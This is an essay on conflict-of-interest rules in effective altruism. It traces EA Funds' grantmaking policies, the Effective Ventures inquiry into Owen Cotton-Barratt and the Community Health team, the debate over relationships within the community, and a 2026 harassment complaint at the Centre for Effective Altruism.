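HowieL's solution was to write two documents, a general policy for the website and a detailed one for people who wanted it. Habryka thought this was reasonable. Grantmakers need exact rules because they apply them, while most donors mainly want to know what the fund does when a conflict comes up.

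### The interim policy

By March 2021 Vollmer, whose forum name is Jonas_, was running EA Funds. *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (Jonas_ and Deere, 2021) mentioned a conflict-of-interest policy that the selection committee had followed. A reader asked whether the policy was public. Vollmer hoped to publish it within weeks, but did not post a version until 13 January 2022, after the reader asked again. That version was an interim text for internal use.

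This policy was much closer to Vollmer's position in the 2020 debate than to Habryka's. It covered any relationship that could significantly bias a manager's judgment, or appear to, and listed romantic relationships, close work relationships, close friendships and living together as examples. A manager with a possible conflict had to tell the fund's chair but did not have to name the type of relationship. By default, the manager stayed out of the discussion and the vote, and gave up access to the evaluation document so that colleagues could write freely. Colleagues could still ask the manager for information or an opinion, as they would an outside referee.

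When a grant involved a manager's partner or best friend, the other managers voted in the evaluation document instead of the usual shared database, presumably so that the recused manager could not see the votes. Managers did not have to disclose conflicts or recusals in the fund's public reports. Penalties for breaking the rules ranged from a recommendation to be more careful, to a warning, to removal from the fund and the return of the grant money.

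EA Funds made an exception for grants that nobody else could evaluate. It would first try to pass the application to another good grantmaker. If that was difficult, it preferred an evaluation by someone with a conflict to a much worse one or none at all. The chair and the executive director had to discuss such cases carefully and consider extra safeguards.

The policy illustrated this with an applicant for a technical AI safety grant who lives with the only fund manager who knows the research area. Other grantmakers in the area are too busy or, in the fund's view, lack good judgment. EA Funds would discuss the conflict, perhaps involve the executive director or the trustees, and might still make the grant.

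This exception is sensible for a rare case, but Habryka had described a fund where often only one or two members understood a project. If he was right, managers could have needed the exception often. The housemate example also allowed them to reject an outside evaluator simply because they thought little of that person's judgment. Jonas_ and Deere's readers could not find out how often this happened, because the fund did not have to publish any of these conflicts.

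### What fund managers did

Four months later, Linch (2022), a guest manager at the LTFF, wrote in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* that conflicts were unavoidable for anyone trying to do the most good as a grantmaker in EA. At first, Linch stepped aside over even small conflicts. By May 2022, Linch would definitely step aside over romantic relationships, very likely over employers and housemates, and probably over close friends. For other relationships, Linch disclosed the tie and usually took part.

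Linch gave much the same reason as Habryka: people with conflicts often have the local knowledge needed for a good decision, and when they step aside, their colleagues have to spend scarce time catching up. Linch also tried to avoid becoming too friendly with grantees, which is hard for someone who controls money. At one event, about seven employees of an organisation Linch had recommended for a grant each came over to say thank you.

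A reader asked whether these habits fitted the interim policy. Caleb Parikh, who had replaced Vollmer as head of EA Funds, thought they did. He said that managers who were unsure what to do were often advised to carry on as usual, or to join the discussion but not vote. The policy's written default was to stay out of both the discussion and the vote. Because the advice concerned doubtful cases, it may not have broken the policy, but it suggests that practice was looser than the written policy.

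The same reader argued on Linch's post that if a project on human-made existential risks can get funding only with a close friend's vote, the fund should turn it down. Such projects can do harm as well as good, and it is often very hard to tell which, so a small bias could change the decision. This is a serious problem for Karnofsky's case in "Hits-based Giving", where a failed grant achieves nothing. If a failed grant can make things worse, a biased grantmaker may do more damage than a missed opportunity.

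Parikh still intended to publish a polished policy but had no date for it. Nine months later, in February 2023, Kaufman found in *Make Conflict of Interest Policies Public* that the EA Funds website repeatedly cited its policy without linking to it. One of these citations was on the help page *Will the EA Infrastructure Fund make grants to Effective Ventures Foundation*, which is about grants to the charity that housed EA Funds. Kaufman argued that if a policy is public, people worried about a grant can check which rules the funder was supposed to follow.

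No polished version seems to have appeared since. In November 2023 Wise listed an "EA Funds policy" as an example, but this may have been the interim text. In April 2025, *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025) announced that EA Funds would join the centre, so the 2022 rules may no longer apply.

### Wise's recommendations

Wise wanted policies to cover the fund's own grantmakers, volunteers, regrantors (people who hand out part of a larger funder's money), and perhaps anyone whom funders regularly ask about applicants. One remark from an informal adviser can get an application rejected, and the applicant may never know about it.

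Wise advises grantmakers not to date people they have funded. The earlier texts, Habryka's draft and the interim policy, dealt with ties that exist when someone applies. Neither had a rule against starting a relationship after the grant, when the grantee may be hoping for a renewal.

If a serious conflict exists or develops, Wise recommends telling the other person that someone else will decide on their future applications. This is one of the most useful parts of the advice, because the applicant no longer has to wonder whether they will lose their income after a break-up. But a fund with only one expert in the area might struggle to keep that promise. Wise also suggests making the policy public, or at least showing it to grantees, so they can recognise a breach.

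Here is how the three sets of rules would treat a grantmaker with four different ties to an applicant.

| Tie to the applicant | Habryka's draft, 2020 | EA Funds interim policy, 2022 | Wise's advice, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current partner | Recusal from the vote, normally unpublished | Recusal from discussion and vote by default; colleagues vote in a separate document | An example of a "high" conflict; silent on whether recusal is required |
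| Housemate | May vote, but the fund then publishes the tie | Recusal from discussion and vote by default | Disclose; no recusal needed |
| Close friend | Disclose; may vote | Recusal from discussion and vote by default | Disclose friendships; no recusal needed; silent on whether close friends differ |
| Partner until 18 months ago | May vote, but the fund then publishes the tie if it was "substantial" | Silent on former partners; the general test of bias applies | Listed as a tie to consider; silent on the remedy |

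The three approaches differ most over housemates. Suppose the only manager who understands a project lives with the applicant. Under Habryka's draft, the manager could vote, and donors would read about the shared house. Under the interim policy, the manager might still evaluate the grant through the exception, but the fund would not have to tell donors about the tie. Wise would let the manager take part after disclosing the tie, but does not say whether to tell the public.

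In the comments on Wise's post, Nathan Young argued that a grantmaker who sits on a grantee's board need not always step aside, because funders outside EA often take board seats to keep some control over large grants. Jeff Kaufman agreed for cases where the funder had deliberately put its employee on the board. But he thought that if a charity applies for the first time and one of its board members happens to work for the fund, that person should disclose the tie and often step aside.

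The LTFF is closing. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a successor with a full-time team, which should have more time to get a second opinion when a grantmaker has a conflict. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* reports that some of the LTFF's managers plan to continue making grants part-time through two other funds. They may face the same shortage of time there.

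## The Effective Ventures inquiry and the argument over private relationships

People who handle complaints in effective altruism, like grantmakers, may have to make official decisions about their friends. In 2021 a woman complained to Julia Wise, of the Community Health team, about the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. Cotton-Barratt was Wise's friend and a trustee of Effective Ventures Foundation UK, the charity that housed her team.

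The complaint stayed mostly private until February 2023, when TIME described the woman's experience without naming him. Wise then identified him to the boards of the British and American charities, and he resigned on 11 February. According to *EV UK board statement on Owen’s resignation*, by Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues, the incident had happened more than five years earlier, before he joined the board in 2020. The trustees commissioned an outside law firm to investigate his behaviour and the team's response.

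Cotton-Barratt apologised on the EA Forum. He wrote that he had suggested the woman for a job, but did not work for the hiring organisation and had no part in its decision. He had seen her as a friend he could be unusually frank with. He later understood that she had felt pressure to match his tone, because he was older and more central in the community. He had known that employers and grantmakers had power over people, but had been "pretty blind" to this softer kind. He also regretted expressing attraction to someone on four other occasions.

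He promised to pause new mentoring, recommending people for funding, introducing them to funders and organising events. One commenter objected that he had set no minimum length for the pause, and that he and his therapist would decide when to end it, with no oversight from anyone else. The criticism seems fair, since he had misjudged his own influence. The same commenter pointed out that funders could still ignore his recommendations for as long as they liked.

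### What the boards found

The law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills, interviewed Cotton-Barratt, Wise, Wise's manager Nicole Ross, former trustee Toby Ord and several women, and read messages from the time. The boards announced their conclusions in January 2024 in Effective Ventures' *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*.

The boards found that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed romantic or sexual interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was. Several were upset by what he said and how often he said it. Some could not easily avoid him, including one who was staying at his house. Some of the incidents happened after Wise had told him that his behaviour was inappropriate. The boards concluded that his behaviour was sexual misconduct and had caused substantial harm, at least part of which he should have foreseen.

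The boards also found that he had handled conflicts of interest inconsistently. He had recused himself in at least one professional matter involving a woman he had expressed interest in, but did not seem to have acknowledged other potential conflicts. The boards gave no details of these, so outsiders can't tell whether he influenced anyone's job or funding.

The boards banned him for two years from working or volunteering for Effective Ventures, attending its events and joining its shared offices. They counted the ban from his resignation, so about half of it had already passed. He had been out of the events and offices for most of that time. Catherine Low, of the Community Health team, wrote in late 2023 that Effective Ventures had not allowed him into either for nine months. He also had to complete training on sexual misconduct before coming back, and to ask the boards' permission for overnight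 events even after the ban. The boards could veto any grant he applied for from an Effective Ventures project during the ban.

Cotton-Barratt accepted the restrictions and called the general impression given by the findings "broadly accurate". He questioned the finding that in at least one case he had kept trying to contact a woman after she asked him to stop. He thought he knew which case the boards meant. He wrote that he had taken her refusal as settled and had not realised that she would read some of what he said afterwards as continued interest. He could not show the boards his evidence without revealing who she was.

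Readers cannot settle this, because only the boards and their lawyers saw the full report, and the boards advised people to put less weight on their summary than on a detailed account. But the case against him does not depend on the disputed finding. He agreed with most of the rest, and had told the Community Health team about a couple of the incidents himself.

In the comments, several people who knew Cotton-Barratt vouched for his character and attributed his behaviour to misreading people. One woman described him as kind and supportive when she was a newcomer in her late teens, but a former colleague wrote that he had favourites and treated others very poorly. One commenter noted that readers knew Cotton-Barratt as a person but the anonymous women only as abstractions, a problem that also affects anyone handling a complaint about a friend.

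### A complaint about a friend and trustee

Wise gave her own account in the comments on the statement by Zabel and colleagues. She and Cotton-Barratt lived in different countries and were not close, but their families had spent time together. She told the woman about the friendship at the start. She and the woman went ahead because neither could think of a better option, although the woman thought it unhealthy for EA that powerful people were so entwined. Wise spoke to Cotton-Barratt and some of his colleagues. He apologised, and the woman wrote that she felt relieved.

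Wise later learned of other incidents, some of them from Cotton-Barratt himself. A few months before the TIME article, he told her that he had made another woman uncomfortable. Wise did not contact the woman and later considered this a mistake, because she had heard only his side of the story. Friendship may have led her to trust his account, but a busy caseworker who had never met him might have made the same mistake, so it is hard to say how much the friendship mattered.

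The boards found no clear evidence that Wise had been unduly biased in his favour. But they found that the team had no formal procedure for handing such a case to a colleague, and that the appearance of bias had undermined the credibility of her investigation. They also criticised the team for not doing enough to get more information from at least one of the women. They considered suspending or dismissing staff but decided that the mistakes, which they believed were unintentional, did not justify it.

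Cotton-Barratt's seat on the board was a separate conflict because it gave him formal authority over the organisation that employed Wise. One commenter had the impression that the trustees rarely interfered with the organisation, but was confused that the first accounts disclosed the friendship without discussing the board seat as a conflict. Wise acknowledged that she had not properly thought through his role on the board.

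Wise had told two people with board roles about parts of the case. One was Ord, who was then a trustee, but she approached him in his role as a staff member at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Cotton-Barratt also worked. The other was Ross, a colleague who later became her manager and who was on the board of the American charity but took no part in the boards' handling of the investigation. Neither conversation led to a report to the full boards, and there was no policy on when to make one. Asked whether the boards would ever have learned of the case without the TIME article, Wise said she hoped so but that they might not have.

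The two conflicts need different remedies. Another caseworker would not have had the conflict created by the friendship, but would still have been investigating a trustee of their own employer. Only an outside investigator could have avoided this second conflict.

The boards had a similar conflict in 2024, when they ruled on a former trustee and their own staff. The law firm gathered the evidence, but the boards decided what to do about it. They could have been too lenient with a former colleague, or too strict because the Charity Commission was then investigating the charity. The public summary contains too little evidence to judge either possibility.

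### What changed

The boards told the Community Health team to write policies on conflicts of interest and on when to escalate a case, and required the charities' senior lawyers to approve them. The team had already spent months on its own review under its interim head, Chana Messinger. It had asked seven outside professionals for advice, in fields such as law and human resources, and had gone back over many past cases. By early 2024 these were the main changes:

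| Problem | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Wise handled a case about a friend | The team counts more ties as conflicts, and would give the same case to someone else |
| One person's judgement had few checks | More than one caseworker sees most cases, especially those about powerful people |
| Caseworkers could miss a pattern of complaints | The team is building a system to flag complaints about the same person |
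| Wise did not hear one woman's side | Caseworkers contact people for more information more readily |
| The full boards learned of the case late | The team escalates more often to boards, lawyers and human resources staff |
| The boards did not routinely vet new members with the team | They ask the team first, and do fuller background checks |

Wise wrote that handing over a case had become easier because the team had grown. On one difficult case, two caseworkers wrote up their proposals separately before comparing them, which took longer but made it less likely that one person's view would decide the outcome.

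The team had not yet worked out how to handle complaints about Effective Ventures' own leaders. It planned to ask someone outside the charities for an independent view, but warned that it might not always find someone suitable and willing. The boards' authority was also temporary, because Effective Ventures' projects were becoming separate organisations that would eventually set their own rules.

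Others in the community have since written down similar rules. Cheng (2025), in *EA Forum moderator conflict of interest policy*, reports that the forum's moderators adopted theirs in July 2025. A moderator with a conflict tells the other moderators, and the larger the conflict, the stronger the case for someone else to take the lead. The conflicted moderator can usually still give an opinion.

### Should the job or the relationship give way?

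The resignation also set off an argument about whether people in EA should date each other so much. Some critics wanted less polyamory or fewer casual relationships. Others answered that consenting adults' private lives were nobody else's business.

Jeff Kaufman replied to the second group in a forum post on 24 February 2023, in which he disclosed that his wife was on the Community Health team. (He is married to Wise.) He imagined a grantmaker who is sleeping with the head of an organisation they might fund. Both are honest and self-aware, and both understand the power involved. Kaufman argued that the relationship would still harm other people:

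- Other grantees would feel pressure to sleep with grantmakers, and might hide their reluctance so well that the grantmaker saw only interest.
- The donors behind the grantmaker could reasonably worry that affection had clouded the decision, or that the two had made a bargain.
- People who wanted to exploit applicants would have a reason to become grantmakers.

Recusal deals with much of the second harm and some of the first. An applicant has less to gain from dating a grantmaker if that grantmaker can then no longer vote on the application. This only works if applicants know the rule, which is another reason to publish it. Recusal does little about the third harm, because someone who pressures an applicant does so before there is a relationship to declare.

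In another post, a London freelancer who worked mostly for EA clients and was dating two other EAs defended the overlap between work and social life. The freelancer found it easier to trust friends, be honest with them and work hard for them. People in EA also tend to share values and interests, so it is unsurprising that they become friends and partners. But the freelancer conceded that the overlap creates conflicts of interest, especially where many people are polyamorous, and that it can shut out people who work in EA but don't socialise there. The freelancer added that those who depend on EA for their job, home and friends may find it hard to leave, or even to think clearly about whether they still agree with it.

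The freelancer objected mainly to the proposed remedy, because any serious attempt to separate work from social life would mean getting people not to date, befriend or live with someone they otherwise would have. Calling this a "norm" or a "nudge" did not make it much better, in the freelancer's view, because the harm lay in the relationships that never began, and a gentle norm that worked would prevent as many of them as a strict rule.

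Kaufman thought people already accepted norms that went beyond consent, such as those against cheating on a partner or sleeping with a bandmate. He thought the question was which norms to have, and said he did not know.

The two still agreed that an organisation could change someone's role when a relationship gave them power over a partner. If a manager and a member of their team fell in love, the freelancer would congratulate them and find the junior person another manager. The freelancer reasoned that a good partner is harder to replace than a good manager, so the job should usually be what changes.

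Commenters objected that the manager might have abused their power before the relationship began, and that a university dean would be unlikely to congratulate a professor for dating a student. Some people also care more about their job than about a casual relationship. In a specialised field such as AI safety, a researcher may have only one or two likely funders, who could be as hard to replace as a partner.

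The freelancer's approach works only if someone independent can take over, so conflicts are even harder to manage in small organisations. One commenter imagined a team of five whose chief executive is dating an employee. The employee can get a new manager, but that manager still reports to the chief executive. Kaufman described a small funder with only one grantmaker in a field. The funder could refuse to fund the organisation where the grantmaker's partner works, or the grantmaker could resign or give up the relationship. He thought all three options had serious drawbacks.

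The freelancer has the better argument against informal pressure when the norm is a general one. Discouraging everyone in EA from dating each other would prevent many relationships that have nothing to do with a grant or a job. It could also lead to shame and lying, as a commenter on Kaufman's post warned of overly strict norms, and a funder cannot manage a conflict that its staff are hiding. A norm limited to grantmakers and the people they might fund would prevent far fewer relationships and would address the harms Kaufman described.

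Another commenter proposed that EA's companies should set rules about relationships because they have hierarchies and money, but that the wider community should not, because it is a group of friends. This would protect most private relationships and apply rules only where somebody could enforce them. Others replied that the boundary was often unclear, because new projects start all the time and friends can suddenly end up making decisions about each other. For example, the leader of a university group may be a friend to its members, but can also recommend who goes on a paid retreat with funders.

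Cotton-Barratt's case is also a problem for the proposal, because a rule for managers or grantmakers might not have applied to him. By his account, he was neither the woman's employer nor part of the organisation considering her for a job. But he had put her name forward, and she was staying in his house. Organisations could partly address this by paying for candidates' hotels and asking the people who recommend them about personal ties. But much of his influence came from his standing in the community, which no single employer controlled.

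### The 2026 complaint

Two years after the boards announced their reforms, another case raised doubts about them. Fran (2026), who worked on the Centre for Effective Altruism's events team, wrote in *CEA's response to sexual harassment* that in November 2024 a colleague sent several people at the centre, including its chief executive, a document that contained private and sexualised material about her. She found out only because one of the recipients told her informally.

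Fran went to the Community Health team. As she understood it, the team tried to step in, but the centre told it not to get involved in a human resources matter. Nothing happened for about nine months, until she filed a formal complaint in August 2025.

The centre had an outside lawyer decide whether the document was harassment, and the lawyer decided that it was, but the centre's own legal team conducted the interviews. The centre did not investigate the managers who had read the document and done nothing, although its policy required managers to act on suspected harassment. It told Fran that investigating them would have delayed the result, and that it had wanted to finish quickly for her benefit. The decision not to investigate them also spared the organisation's leaders from scrutiny, and someone outside the centre should have made it.

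Fran resigned and appealed to the board, which appointed an outside investigator. He found that the document was sexual harassment under British equality law and that the centre had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The centre had told him that its staff valued candid conversations with their managers, but he did not accept this as an excuse. Fran later said that the investigator had seen no evidence of managers recognising the harassment and deliberately ignoring it.

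Zachary Robinson, the chief executive, apologised publicly in March 2026 and accepted that the centre had made serious mistakes. He said the colleague had written the document to complain about someone's behaviour, and managers had concentrated on handling that complaint confidentially and failed to see that the document itself needed investigating. Fran did not find this convincing, because at least 11 people in an organisation of about 50 had eventually gained access to the document.

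By then the colleague had left, and the centre had hired an experienced human resources manager and written a new policy on professional and personal interactions. Fran doubted another policy would help, because the centre had already updated its anti-harassment policy after the earlier scandal. Robinson also thought ordinary training would not be enough.

Most of this account comes from one side, but Robinson confirmed the central failure to act. By Fran's account, the centre kept the Community Health team away from the case, so it is not good evidence that the team's new casework methods failed. The weakness was one the team had left unresolved in early 2024, when it had no settled way to deal with complaints involving its own leaders. An outsider examined the managers' inaction only on appeal, after Fran had resigned.
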